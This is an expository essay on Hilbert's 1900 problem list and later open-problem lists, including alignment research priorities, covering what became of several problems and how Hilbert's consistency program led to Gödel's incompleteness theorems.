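# Hilbert's problems and other open-problem lists as stepping stones to larger goals

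## Open problems, problem lists and larger goals

An open problem is a stated question that nobody has yet answered. Mathematicians have long published lists of such problems, partly to record what they don't know and partly to direct other people's work. The best known is the list of 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert put forward in 1900 for the new century. The American mathematician Stephen Smale drew up a list of 18 in 1998. Two years later the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Researchers in other fields, including AI safety, have since copied the format.

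People who write problem lists usually hope that work on the problems will advance something larger, such as a theory or a whole field. Sometimes it has, but some famous problems were solved without bringing the larger goal much closer.

### The basic vocabulary

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone believes or proposes to be true but nobody has proved. Christian Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). For example, 20 = 3 + 17. The conjecture was still open in September 2026.

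A proof is a chain of reasoning that establishes a statement for every case at once. In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) asked that it take a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. For instance, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). No number of confirming examples can replace such an argument. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

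A single failure of this kind is called a counterexample, and it disproves the conjecture. Counterexamples to serious conjectures can be very hard to find. In 1946 Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, considered n points in a plane and conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The conjecture stood for eighty years. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the company announced in May 2026.

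An axiom system is a list of statements that mathematicians accept without proof and use to prove others. One axiom of ordinary arithmetic, for example, is that every whole number has a successor. "Proved" therefore always means proved from some axioms. Working mathematicians can mostly ignore this, but it turned out to matter a great deal for some of Hilbert's problems.

An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that a person or machine can follow mechanically and that ends with the right answer for every input of the intended kind. For example, one algorithm finds the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then repeating with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. The remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6, the last remainder before 0.

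Ordinary proofs are written in prose, and their authors leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. The most widely used such language is Lean, which its creator Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a complete formal proof in it:

`example : 17 + 18 = 35 := rfl`

The part between the colon and `:=` is the claim. The part after `:=` is the proof, here an instruction to compute both sides and confirm that they agree. The sum comes from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who uses it in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* to make the point that Lean can certify that a theorem is correct but not that it is interesting. Lean also checks only the proof of the statement somebody typed in, so a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same thing as the original problem.

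### Problems, programs and lists

A problem is definite if one can say in advance what would settle it. One of Hilbert's examples is whether the Euler–Mascheroni constant is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of two whole numbers. The constant is about 0.577 and is the limit, as n grows, of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n minus the natural logarithm of n. One can see that producing such a ratio, or proving that none exists, would settle the question, even without knowing how to do either.

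A research program is a broad aim with a proposed route, and no single proof completes it. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers gives an example from graph theory (the study of networks of points and links), where one general goal is to find finer classifications of networks. People can work toward that goal for decades and disagree about how far they have come. He suggests that a good measure of progress is whether a new classification lets people solve interesting problems. So a program seems to need definite problems, if only as evidence of progress. Michael Harris makes a stronger claim in a passage from *Mathematics without Apologies* that the blog post *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes. Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands were among the most ambitious theory-builders, and Harris says that everything they built was addressed to specific old problems.

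A problem list is a published selection of open problems, meant to direct other people's research. It expresses a judgement about where effort should go, and nobody can prove or refute that judgement as they could a conjecture. Hilbert conceded that it is difficult and often impossible to judge the value of a problem beforehand. An entry also need not be a definite problem. Hilbert's sixth, which calls for axioms for physics, is much closer to a program, so it is hard to say whether anyone has solved it.

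### Four payoffs

Work on a problem can yield an answer, a method, a theory or a proof of limits.

Solving a problem sometimes yields little beyond the answer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston thought that the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Mathematicians also wanted a proof that people could understand. He measures the success of mathematics by whether it helps people think more clearly. This may slightly undervalue answers, since anyone whose work depends on a fact can use it as soon as someone proves it.

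An example of a method comes from a problem about a room of N people, in which every two are either acquainted or strangers. Any room of six contains three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. Let R(k) be the smallest N that guarantees a uniform group of k people, all acquainted or all strangers. Erdős wanted to show that R(k) is large, meaning that quite big rooms can avoid such groups. He tossed a coin for each pair rather than taking the obvious approach of constructing a clever arrangement of acquaintances. A group of k people contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that all its coins agree is 2 divided by 2^(k(k − 1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of groups of size k gives the expected number of uniform groups. If that number is below 1, some arrangement must have none. For k = 10 and N = 32 there are 64,512,240 groups, and the expected number of uniform ones is about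 0.000004, so R(10) is more than 32. In general, R(k) is at least 2^(k/2).

Hardly anyone needs to know the result itself. Gowers points out that it is famous because it opened the way for probabilistic arguments throughout the subject. He also rated a companion question very highly, whether the upper bound of 4^k can be improved, because he thought a solution would almost certainly require a major new technique. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe brought the base below 4, and they needed a new technique to do it.

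The standard example of a problem that led to a theory dates from 1696, when Johann Bernoulli challenged his contemporaries to find the curve down which a bead slides from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. Ordinary calculus finds the number that makes some quantity greatest or least, but here the unknown is an entire curve. Hilbert traced the calculus of variations, the general theory of such questions, to this problem and others like it. The solution to Bernoulli's problem, a cycloid (the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel), matters far less now than the theory.

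Proofs that something is impossible go back to antiquity. The diagonal of a square with side 1 has length √2. Suppose that √2 equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even, say p = 2r. Substituting gives q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms. Hence no such fraction exists. Hilbert counted impossibility results of this kind as full solutions, "although in another sense than that originally intended". They can also lead to new discoveries, and his example is the perpetual motion machine. After many failures to build one, physicists asked what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible, and this question led them to the conservation of energy.

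A single problem may be useful in several of these ways over the decades. In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced runs of every length (3, 7, 11, 15 is a run of four). They hoped in part to make progress on whether the primes contain such runs. Terence Tao's *What is good mathematics?* traces the later work. Felix Behrend found a counterexample to a more ambitious version, which ruled out a class of elementary approaches. Endre Szemerédi proved the conjecture in the 1970s, and a lemma from his proof, about approximating very large networks by simple ones, proved useful well outside the original question. Hillel Furstenberg then proved the theorem again by translating it into the study of dynamical systems, and he and others built a theory on that translation. The primes are too sparse for Szemerédi's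 theorem to apply to them directly, but it was a main ingredient in Ben Green and Tao's 2004 proof that the primes contain runs of every length.

Because the payoffs so often came together, mathematicians could count solved problems and trust that the rest would follow. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, doubts that this is still safe. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it, and he expects AI tools to produce correct, even formally checked proofs that no human understands well enough to explain. His version of the goal includes solving the problem, digesting the proof and working it into the definitive theory of the field. Some early evidence does not support his worry. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture provided a method as well as an answer. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques had solved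 other important problems within days, and that people substantially improved the original result within weeks.

### Three relations between a problem and a goal

A stepping stone is a problem that people work on because its solution contributes to a larger goal. Stepping stones can relate to their goals in quite different ways.

The simplest way a problem can serve a larger goal is by being part of it. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York to write proofs in Lean. One target was the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The project already had a "blueprint", which listed every intermediate statement (or lemma) and showed how they depend on one another. Participants worked through the missing lemmas, and Kontorovich completed the last step. Nobody has to argue that a given lemma helps, because the blueprint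 shows where it is used. But a blueprint like this can exist only when someone already knows the whole route to a proof, and for most famous open problems nobody does.

The problem may instead be a toy analogue, an easier version of the goal for which more tools are available. Hilbert thought that most failures in mathematics come from leaving simpler problems unsolved. An easier version of Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 20 = 8 + 12, where 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Every prime qualifies, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the easier version. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved the easier version for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then proved it for every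 even number above 2 without that assumption, and the proof passed a check in Lean, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports. The theorem does not imply Goldbach's conjecture, because the two numbers need not be prime. The work will help with the conjecture only if its method can be adapted to primes, which nobody has yet shown.

Finally, the problem may be a special case of a broader theory that has yet to be developed. Bernoulli challenged the best mathematicians in Europe to find the curve of quickest descent, a problem that is now a textbook exercise in the calculus of variations. Hilbert observed that people often fail at a problem because they have not found the more general standpoint from which it appears as one link in a chain. But he did not think it better to skip the special case and build the theory directly, warning that whoever looks for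 methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain".

### AI alignment and problem substitution

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much of the research in practice concerns only whether systems behave as intended, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. People write the field's problem lists for practical reasons. Casper and Mindermann (2026) want the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* to attract investment, inform funders and help rival companies and countries agree on where research effort should go.

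Problem substitution means solving an easier neighbouring problem and treating it as progress on the original without showing the link. In a mild case, 新智元's headline announces a major breakthrough on Goldbach's conjecture, although the article explains that GPT-6 Astra proved the weaker statement. John Wentworth makes a much more serious charge against most alignment research in *The Field of AI Alignment*, comparing the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He attributes this partly to selection, because newcomers who take on hard problems correctly see that they are getting nowhere and leave, while those who take on easy problems have results to show, so they stay and keep getting funded.

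Wentworth mostly takes the charge as given and tries to explain it. An obvious reply to the charge is that Hilbert recommended simplifying problems. Working on an easy problem is therefore not evidence of substitution. The test is whether anybody has shown how solving the easy problem bears on the hard one. Mathematicians can often check this because they can state both problems exactly. Alignment researchers find it harder because they do not agree on the goal. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find that "alignment" refers to three different ideals (systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen society, and systems that do not take over), and argue that a step towards one can be a step away from another. They ask researchers to distinguish such ideals from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure.

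Mathematicians have worked through published problem lists for more than a century, long enough to compare what the lists' authors hoped for with what the solutions led to. When does work on a listed problem advance the larger goal?

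## Hilbert's 1900 lecture and the fate of its 23 problems

Mathematicians have had longer to work on Hilbert's list than on any of its successors, so it offers the most evidence on this question. Hilbert presented it in Paris at the second International Congress of Mathematicians, when he was 38 and already among the most respected mathematicians of his generation. According to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), the organizers expected 1,000 people and 250 came.

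Hilbert finished his text too late for the congress programme, as the historian Grattan-Guinness recounts in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000). He spoke at the Sorbonne on the morning of 8 August 1900, in the section on bibliography and history rather than in a plenary session, and had time for only ten problems. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for an American journal, wrote that "a rather desultory discussion" followed. Only two people commented. Giuseppe Peano said that colleagues of his had already essentially solved the second problem, and Rudolf Mehmke made a point about numerical methods that bore on the 13th. Two weeks later, Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress without mentioning his lecture. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences soon printed all 23 problems, and full French and English translations appeared in 1902.

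### What Hilbert wanted from a problem

Before presenting his list, Hilbert explained what makes a good problem. It should be clear, because complications put people off. It should also be difficult enough to entice them, but not so inaccessible that their efforts come to nothing. He did not require a problem to look important, and gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, an "apparently unimportant" question that had led Ernst Kummer to ideas at the centre of number theory.

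Hilbert advised looking for a more general standpoint and also for easier problems. He thought the easier problems mattered more, provided they were solved with methods as perfect as possible and with concepts that generalize. By that standard, someone who solves an easy problem with a trick that works nowhere else has gained little.

Hilbert accepted impossibility proofs and went on to make a much bolder claim, that every definite mathematical problem must have either an answer or a proof that no answer is possible. He admitted that nobody had proved this, and Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 made it very hard to maintain.

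Hilbert doubted that anyone can judge a problem's value in advance, but he did make one general prediction when he introduced the 23rd problem. He said he had mostly chosen problems "as definite and special as possible" because such problems attract people most and often have the most lasting influence. After 126 years, we can check this against his own list.

### The scorecard

The 23 entries differ greatly in form. Grattan-Guinness complains that Hilbert never thought carefully about the difference between a problem and a research programme, and that several entries are really groups of problems. In the table below, an entry is "definite" if Hilbert's wording seems to fix what would settle it, "vague" if he asked for something but left open what would count as an answer, and "area" if he named a field to develop. Some of these labels are debatable. The last column gives the verdicts in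 the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (June 2026).

| No. | What Hilbert asked for | Form | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether any infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers | Definite | Complicated |
| 2 | A proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction | Definite | Complicated |
| 3 | Two pyramids of equal base and height that no cutting and reassembling can turn into each other | Definite | Resolved |
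| 4 | The geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths | Vague | Too vague |
| 5 | How far the theory of continuous transformations can do without calculus | Vague | Resolved for some cases |
| 6 | Axioms for physics | Area | Resolved for some cases |
| 7 | A proof that numbers such as 2^√2 solve no polynomial equation with integer coefficients | Definite | Resolved |
| 8 | The Riemann hypothesis and other questions about primes | Definite | Unresolved |
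| 9 | The most general reciprocity law (a rule about solving equations modulo primes) | Vague | Complicated |
| 10 | A procedure that tells whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution | Definite | Resolved |
| 11 | A theory of quadratic forms, such as x² + 4xy + y², with more general coefficients | Vague | Resolved for some cases |
| 12 | Functions whose values generate certain number fields | Vague | Unresolved |
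| 13 | A proof that functions of two variables cannot solve the general equation of degree 7 | Definite | Resolved for some cases |
| 14 | A proof that certain systems of functions have finitely many building blocks | Definite | Resolved |
| 15 | A rigorous basis for Hermann Schubert's methods of counting geometric figures | Area | Complicated |
| 16 | The possible shapes of algebraic curves and surfaces | Vague | Unresolved |
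| 17 | Whether squares suffice to express every polynomial that is never negative | Definite | Resolved |
| 18 | Questions about symmetry, tilings and the densest packing of spheres | Definite | Resolved |
| 19 | Whether certain optimization problems have only very smooth solutions | Definite | Complicated |
| 20 | Whether such problems always have a solution, if need be in an extended sense | Vague | Complicated |
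| 21 | A proof that differential equations with prescribed behaviour exist | Definite | Resolved |
| 22 | Single-valued functions that describe complicated curves and surfaces | Vague | Resolved for some cases |
| 23 | Further development of the calculus of variations | Area | Complicated |

One of these verdicts is now out of date. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The 8th problem also includes Goldbach's conjecture, so the proof does not resolve all of it.

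All seven problems listed as "resolved" without qualification are definite questions. This is partly a matter of logic, since people can hardly agree that a question is closed if they do not agree on what it means. This pattern does not show how influential the problems were, which can only be judged by looking at what happened to individual problems.

### The 3rd, 21st and 13th problems

Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of equal area. Hilbert suspected that the same is not true of solids. This mattered to him because Carl Friedrich Gauss had regretted that the proof that pyramids of equal base and height have equal volumes needs a limiting process. If some pair of such pyramids cannot be cut and reassembled into each other, no simpler proof by dissection can work in general.

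Hilbert's student Max Dehn, aged 22, proved him right in 1900, so quickly that the printed lecture includes a note about it. Someone had solved the problem earlier without publishing, according to Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run*.

Dehn looked for a quantity that cutting leaves unchanged. In modern terms, it uses a function f on angles such that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(180°) = 0. The quantity is the sum, over all edges of the solid, of the edge's length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there. A cut across an edge divides its length in two, and a cut along an edge divides its angle in two, so the total stays the same in both cases. Any new edges contribute nothing to the total, because the angles around them add up to 180° or 360°.

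A cube has total 0, because f(90°) is half of f(180°), which is 0. In a regular tetrahedron (a pyramid with four equal triangular faces), the angle is about 70.53°, which is not a rational multiple of 180°, so f can be chosen to equal 1 at that angle. A regular tetrahedron with edges of length s then has total 6s, so it cannot be cut up and reassembled into a cube. Two pyramids of the kind Hilbert had asked for also have different totals.

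Dehn's work led to a result that went beyond Hilbert's question. In 1965 Jean-Pierre Sydler, an amateur mathematician, proved that two solids can be cut and reassembled into each other exactly when they have the same volume and the same value of Dehn's quantity. Papadopoulos (2013), in *On Hilbert's fourth problem*, describes this as the completion of Dehn's theory.

The 21st problem looked equally definite, but mathematicians had the wrong answer for about 80 years. It concerns how the solutions of a differential equation change when one follows them around a singular point, where the equation breaks down. For example, y′ = y/(2z) has the solution y = √z, and one trip around z = 0 turns √z into −√z. With several solutions, each trip mixes them according to a fixed rule, which can be written as a matrix. Hilbert wanted a proof that for any choice of singular points and matrices, there is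 a matching equation of a well-behaved type, known as Fuchsian.

Hilbert thought that counting parameters made a positive answer to his 21st problem probable. The count actually shows that the answer is negative for single equations in general, so mathematicians took the question to be about systems of equations, as *Constructive Solutions to the Riemann–Hilbert Problem and Middle Convolution* (2015) explains. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a proof that mathematicians accepted, but around 1990 Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample to the general claim. According to *Stable Flags and the Riemann-Hilbert Problem* (2010), Plemelj's argument does work if at least one of the matrices describing how solutions change around a singular point is diagonalizable, meaning that going around that point rescales each of a suitably chosen set of solutions without mixing them.

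The mistake seems to have done less harm than one might expect. *On the origins of Riemann-Hilbert problems in mathematics* (2020) traces the intervening work, most of it on how to construct the systems that people assumed existed. These constructions remain useful in the large class of cases where the systems do exist. In 1957 Helmut Röhrl also extended the question to a much more general setting, although he was not trying to solve Hilbert's version. Because the mistaken claim was definite, a single counterexample was enough to correct it.

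The 13th problem concerns the general equation of degree 7, which can be reduced to the form f⁷ + xf³ + yf² + zf + 1 = 0. The root f depends on the three variables x, y and z. Hilbert expected that f could not be built by nesting functions of only two variables, and he wrote that the proof should cover "any continuous functions". In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that this expectation, taken literally, was wrong. They proved that every continuous function of any number of variables can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition. Multiplication, for example, can be built this way because xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

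But Hilbert posed his 13th problem as one about solving equations, and many mathematicians think he had algebraic functions in mind, which are themselves roots of polynomial equations. Edens and Reichstein (2024) state this version precisely in *Hilbert's 13th problem in prime characteristic*. The resolvent degree of the general equation of degree n is the smallest d such that algebraic functions of at most d variables are enough to build a root. It is 1 for n up to 5. In this version, Hilbert's conjectures are that it is 2, 3 and 4 for degrees 6, 7 and 8, respectively. These values are known upper bounds, but nobody has proved that the resolvent degree is greater than 1 for any n.

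Specialists therefore disagree about whether the problem is solved. *Comments on J. F. Ritt's book "Integration in Finite Terms"* (2019) credits Kolmogorov and Arnold with a negative solution and lists the algebraic version as a separate open question, while *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* (2020) counts the 13th problem itself as still open. Hilbert's wording favours the first reading, although his motive favours the second. The two papers agree on the mathematics, and their disagreement probably matters less than the decline in research that followed. According to the second paper, work on every form of the problem largely collapsed after 1957, despite Arnold's efforts over four decades to revive it. Richard Brauer published the first rigorous definition of resolvent degree only in 1975. The episode comes close to problem substitution, except that Hilbert's own wording invited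 it.

### The 4th, 12th and 23rd problems

Hilbert said he preferred definite problems, so it is doubtful that he made other entries vague on purpose. The historian Jeremy Gray, interviewed by the Simons Foundation, jokes that as Hilbert's lawyer he would plead that they are "vague for a purpose". *On the History of Hilbert's Twelfth Problem* (Schappacher, 1998) likewise counts openness among the qualities Hilbert sought, since an open question can keep people busy for a century. Vague problems may still be useful in this way, even if Hilbert did not intend it.

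In the 4th problem, Hilbert asked for geometries in which the straight line is the shortest path but one of Euclid's usual assumptions about congruent triangles fails. Suppose we measure distance as a taxi drives on a square grid, so that a point 3 blocks east and 4 blocks north is 7 blocks away. A straight line is then a shortest path, but so are many others. Hilbert excluded this case by requiring two sides of a triangle together to be strictly longer than the third. Papadopoulos restates the condition to allow equality, which includes the taxi distance.

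Papadopoulos finds at least five natural settings for Hilbert's fourth problem. Eugenio Beltrami had already settled one of them in the 1860s, and mathematicians have announced solutions several times since. Herbert Busemann worked on the problem for about fifty years, and Papadopoulos says the various approaches had an important influence on several branches of geometry and on the calculus of variations. Hilbert's larger hope was for new geometries that would stand beside Euclid's, as Nikolai Lobachevsky's non-Euclidean geometry does, but Papadopoulos concedes that denying axioms other than the parallel postulate has produced nothing of comparable importance.

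The 12th problem is about number fields, which are built by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, along with every number that arithmetic then produces. A number field is abelian if any two of the symmetries that exchange these roots give the same result in either order. Every abelian field over the rationals lies inside a field generated by values of a single function, e^(2πix), at fractions x. For example, √5 = 1 + 2(ζ + ζ⁴), where ζ = e^(2πi/5). Hilbert wanted functions that generate abelian fields in the same way when the starting field is larger than the rationals.

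He also described the next case as nearly finished. He wrote that if one starts by adding the square root of a negative number to the rationals, another single function, the elliptic modular function, generates the required fields, and that a proof should not be very difficult. This is false, even if one also allows the values of e^(2πix). Schappacher calls what followed a comedy of errors. Hilbert's student Rudolf Fueter published a flawed proof. Heinrich Weber overlooked the problem in his 1908 textbook, and in 1912 another of Hilbert's students, Erich Hecke, still reported that Fueter had proved the claim. Fueter himself found a counterexample in 1914. If one starts from the numbers a + bi with a and b rational, the two functions do not generate the field obtained by adding a fourth root of 1 + 2i. Teiji Takagi established the correct statement in 1920.

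Schappacher argues that Fueter and Weber had the means to refute the claim years earlier and that Hilbert's authority delayed the correction by 14 years. Takagi's own thesis, which he finished under Hilbert in 1901, even contained counterexamples to Fueter's result. But earlier work by Hilbert's school also contributed to a major theory. Takagi relied on it to build class field theory, the general theory of abelian extensions in his 1920 paper.

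The 23rd problem, to develop the calculus of variations further, has no endpoint. Hilbert admitted that it was general and included it because he thought the field deserved more attention. Grattan-Guinness asks why he did not urge the development of every other branch too, and suspects that the choice reflected what Hilbert was working on at the time. The field advanced rapidly in the following decades, with Hilbert among the contributors. Scientific American attributes this in part to his challenge, though how much is hard to say, because no result would have counted as failure.

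### Did the list shape the century?

The usual case for the list's influence rests mostly on prestige. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's who became a leading mathematician, said that anyone who solved one of the problems joined the "honors class" of mathematicians. The proceedings of a 1974 American Mathematical Society symposium on developments arising from the problems fill about 600 pages. *Open problems in mathematical physics* (2017) goes further and credits the 11th and 16th problems with giving rise to subdisciplines, though Hilbert was building on existing work in both.

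The list's influence is hard to separate from that of Hilbert and Göttingen. Göttingen had the leading mathematics department in the world, and Gray says that the place and the person mattered as well as the problems. Dehn, Fueter and Hecke were Hilbert's students, as were Georg Hamel and Paul Funk, who did early work on the 4th problem. Hilbert could have steered them to the same questions without publishing the list.

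Grattan-Guinness thinks the list's glamour "may have distorted priorities somewhat". He points to large gaps in the list. It included little applied mathematics beyond the 6th problem, and Hilbert's discussion of that problem left out electromagnetism, then a major research area. Hilbert praised Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem (how three bodies move under each other's gravity) in his introduction but left both off the list. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, remarked that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research.

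Blumenthal's remark is hard to reconcile with the text. Hilbert named Georg Cantor, Sophus Lie, Leopold Kronecker and Schubert in the titles of four entries, and he took the 8th problem from Bernhard Riemann and the 22nd from Henri Poincaré. The list does have gaps, but they do not show that the omitted fields were later neglected. Functional analysis, which treats functions as points in a space, was missing from the list but flourished, partly through Hilbert's own work between 1903 and 1910. The histories of the 12th and 13th problems seem to be better evidence that the list distorted research, because they show which work people delayed or abandoned.

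Grattan-Guinness also finds it significant that Poincaré, Hilbert's chief rival in breadth, never explicitly took up any of the problems and did not mention them in his own 1908 survey of the future of mathematics. But in 1907 Poincaré and Paul Koebe proved theorems that, according to the Simons Foundation, resolve the 22nd problem in one context. Since that problem grew out of Poincaré's earlier work, he might well have proved them without Hilbert's list.

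No quantitative study of the list's influence appears to exist. *Les autres de l'un* (2012) draws, for a different purpose, on about 500 articles on number theory, the subject of a third of Hilbert's problems, published in French journals between 1870 and 1914. A study could compare the topics of such articles before and after 1900 to see whether research moved towards the problems. It would still be difficult to tell whether the list influenced that research or Hilbert foresaw it, because a good judge of mathematics tends to list problems that others were about to work on anyway.

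## Hilbert's consistency program and Gödel's theorems, 1900 to 1936 and after

Hilbert later expanded the second problem on his list into a research program. The program did not reach its aim, but work on it led to much of modern logic and to the definition of an algorithm.

### From one problem to a program

In 1900 Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic, by which he meant axioms for the real numbers, can never lead to a contradiction. A single contradiction would make the system useless, because every statement would then be provable. If a statement A and its negation are both provable, then for any statement B, "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" together with the negation of A.

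Geometers could already address this worry by treating points as pairs of numbers and checking that the axioms of geometry then hold, so that any contradiction in geometry would also appear in arithmetic. This left open whether arithmetic itself was consistent, and Hilbert wanted a direct proof that it was. He was convinced that known methods, suitably modified, would provide one.

Hilbert sketched such a proof in 1904. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program*, Poincaré objected that it was circular because it relied on induction, the rule that a property holds for every whole number if it holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. Meanwhile, contradictions had turned up in set theory. Bertrand Russell found one in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself exactly if it did not. The Dutch mathematician L. E.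 J. Brouwer, and later Hilbert's student Weyl, rejected standard forms of reasoning that treat infinite collections as finished wholes.

Hilbert answered his critics in three talks in Hamburg in 1921. He proposed to formalize all of classical mathematics and then prove the resulting system consistent, meaning free of contradictions. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols even when its subject is an infinite set. Whether any string is a correct proof of 0 = 1 is therefore a question about finite objects, and Hilbert hoped to answer it by methods so elementary that nobody could doubt them. He called these methods finitary.

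Hilbert's basic example of finitary reasoning uses rows of strokes. Joining 11 to 111 gives the same row as joining 111 to 11, and this is what 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means. For a given prime p, the statement that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 is also finitary, because it only abbreviates a finite list of cases. (Here p! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p.) A statement that some number exists, with no upper limit on its size, is not finitary, since nobody can try all the numbers. A general rule such as 1 + n = n + 1 is acceptable as a template that becomes a specific claim when n is given a value. Consistency has the same form, because it means that any given string of symbols is not a proof of 0 = 1.

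Zach (2026) explains Hilbert's own strategy for a consistency proof in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. Hilbert replaced "there is a number with property A" with statements about a term e, which stands for the smallest number with property A, or for any number at all if none has it. Suppose that a proof of 0 = 1 contains just one such term, for a property that we can check number by number. The only lines in doubt say that if some number t has the property, then e has it too and is no larger than t. We first replace e with 0 throughout. If these lines are all true, the proof derives a false equation from true premises, which is impossible. If one is false, then 0 lacks the property but some particular number k has it. We then test 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, and replace e with the first number that has the property. These lines are now all true, so the supposed proof cannot exist.

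This argument needs no infinite search. But real proofs can contain many such terms nested inside one another, and correcting the value of one can make the value of another wrong. The method therefore also requires a proof that the corrections always end. In 1928 Hilbert announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory in this way. A few years later, von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

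### Gödel's first theorem

Gödel was trying to advance the program when he found its limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, he set out in 1930 to prove the consistency of analysis using only arithmetic. To do this, he needed to define truth for arithmetical statements within arithmetic, which he discovered is impossible. Since provability in a given system can be defined in arithmetic, truth and provability cannot coincide. He then reworked the argument to avoid the notion of truth, which many philosophers around him distrusted.

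Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs an algorithm can check. If F is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its language.

Gödel began by coding statements as numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which we can code as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 factors into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from it. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code number in the same way.

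Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between two numbers, like "x is divisible by y" but far more complicated. F has a formula for this relation and can prove or refute every particular case of it.

Gödel also needed a statement about its own code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains that the construction depends on substitution, which is also mechanical, so arithmetic can describe it. The construction starts with a formula containing the variable x: "F has no proof of the formula obtained by putting the number x into the formula with code x." This formula has its own code, m. Replacing x with m gives G, the statement that F has no proof of the formula obtained by putting m into the formula with code m. That formula is G itself. Strictly speaking, G is a complicated statement about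 whole numbers, and F proves that G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G.

Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a code number, and F could verify that this number codes a proof of G. F would then prove that G is provable, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Hence a consistent F cannot prove G. G is therefore true, because it is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove it.

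To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. If F disproved G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. This is very odd but not an outright contradiction, so consistency alone does not rule it out. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which consistency is enough.

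The theorem concerns one system at a time. It does not show that some truths are absolutely unprovable, though people often read it that way. Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, but the larger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end. The theorem does not apply to some useful theories because they lack the necessary arithmetic of whole numbers. For example, Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal version of Euclid's geometry is complete, meaning it can prove or disprove every statement in its language.

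### What the second theorem rules out

The argument that G is unprovable if F is consistent is quite elementary. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that the second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside F. F then proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

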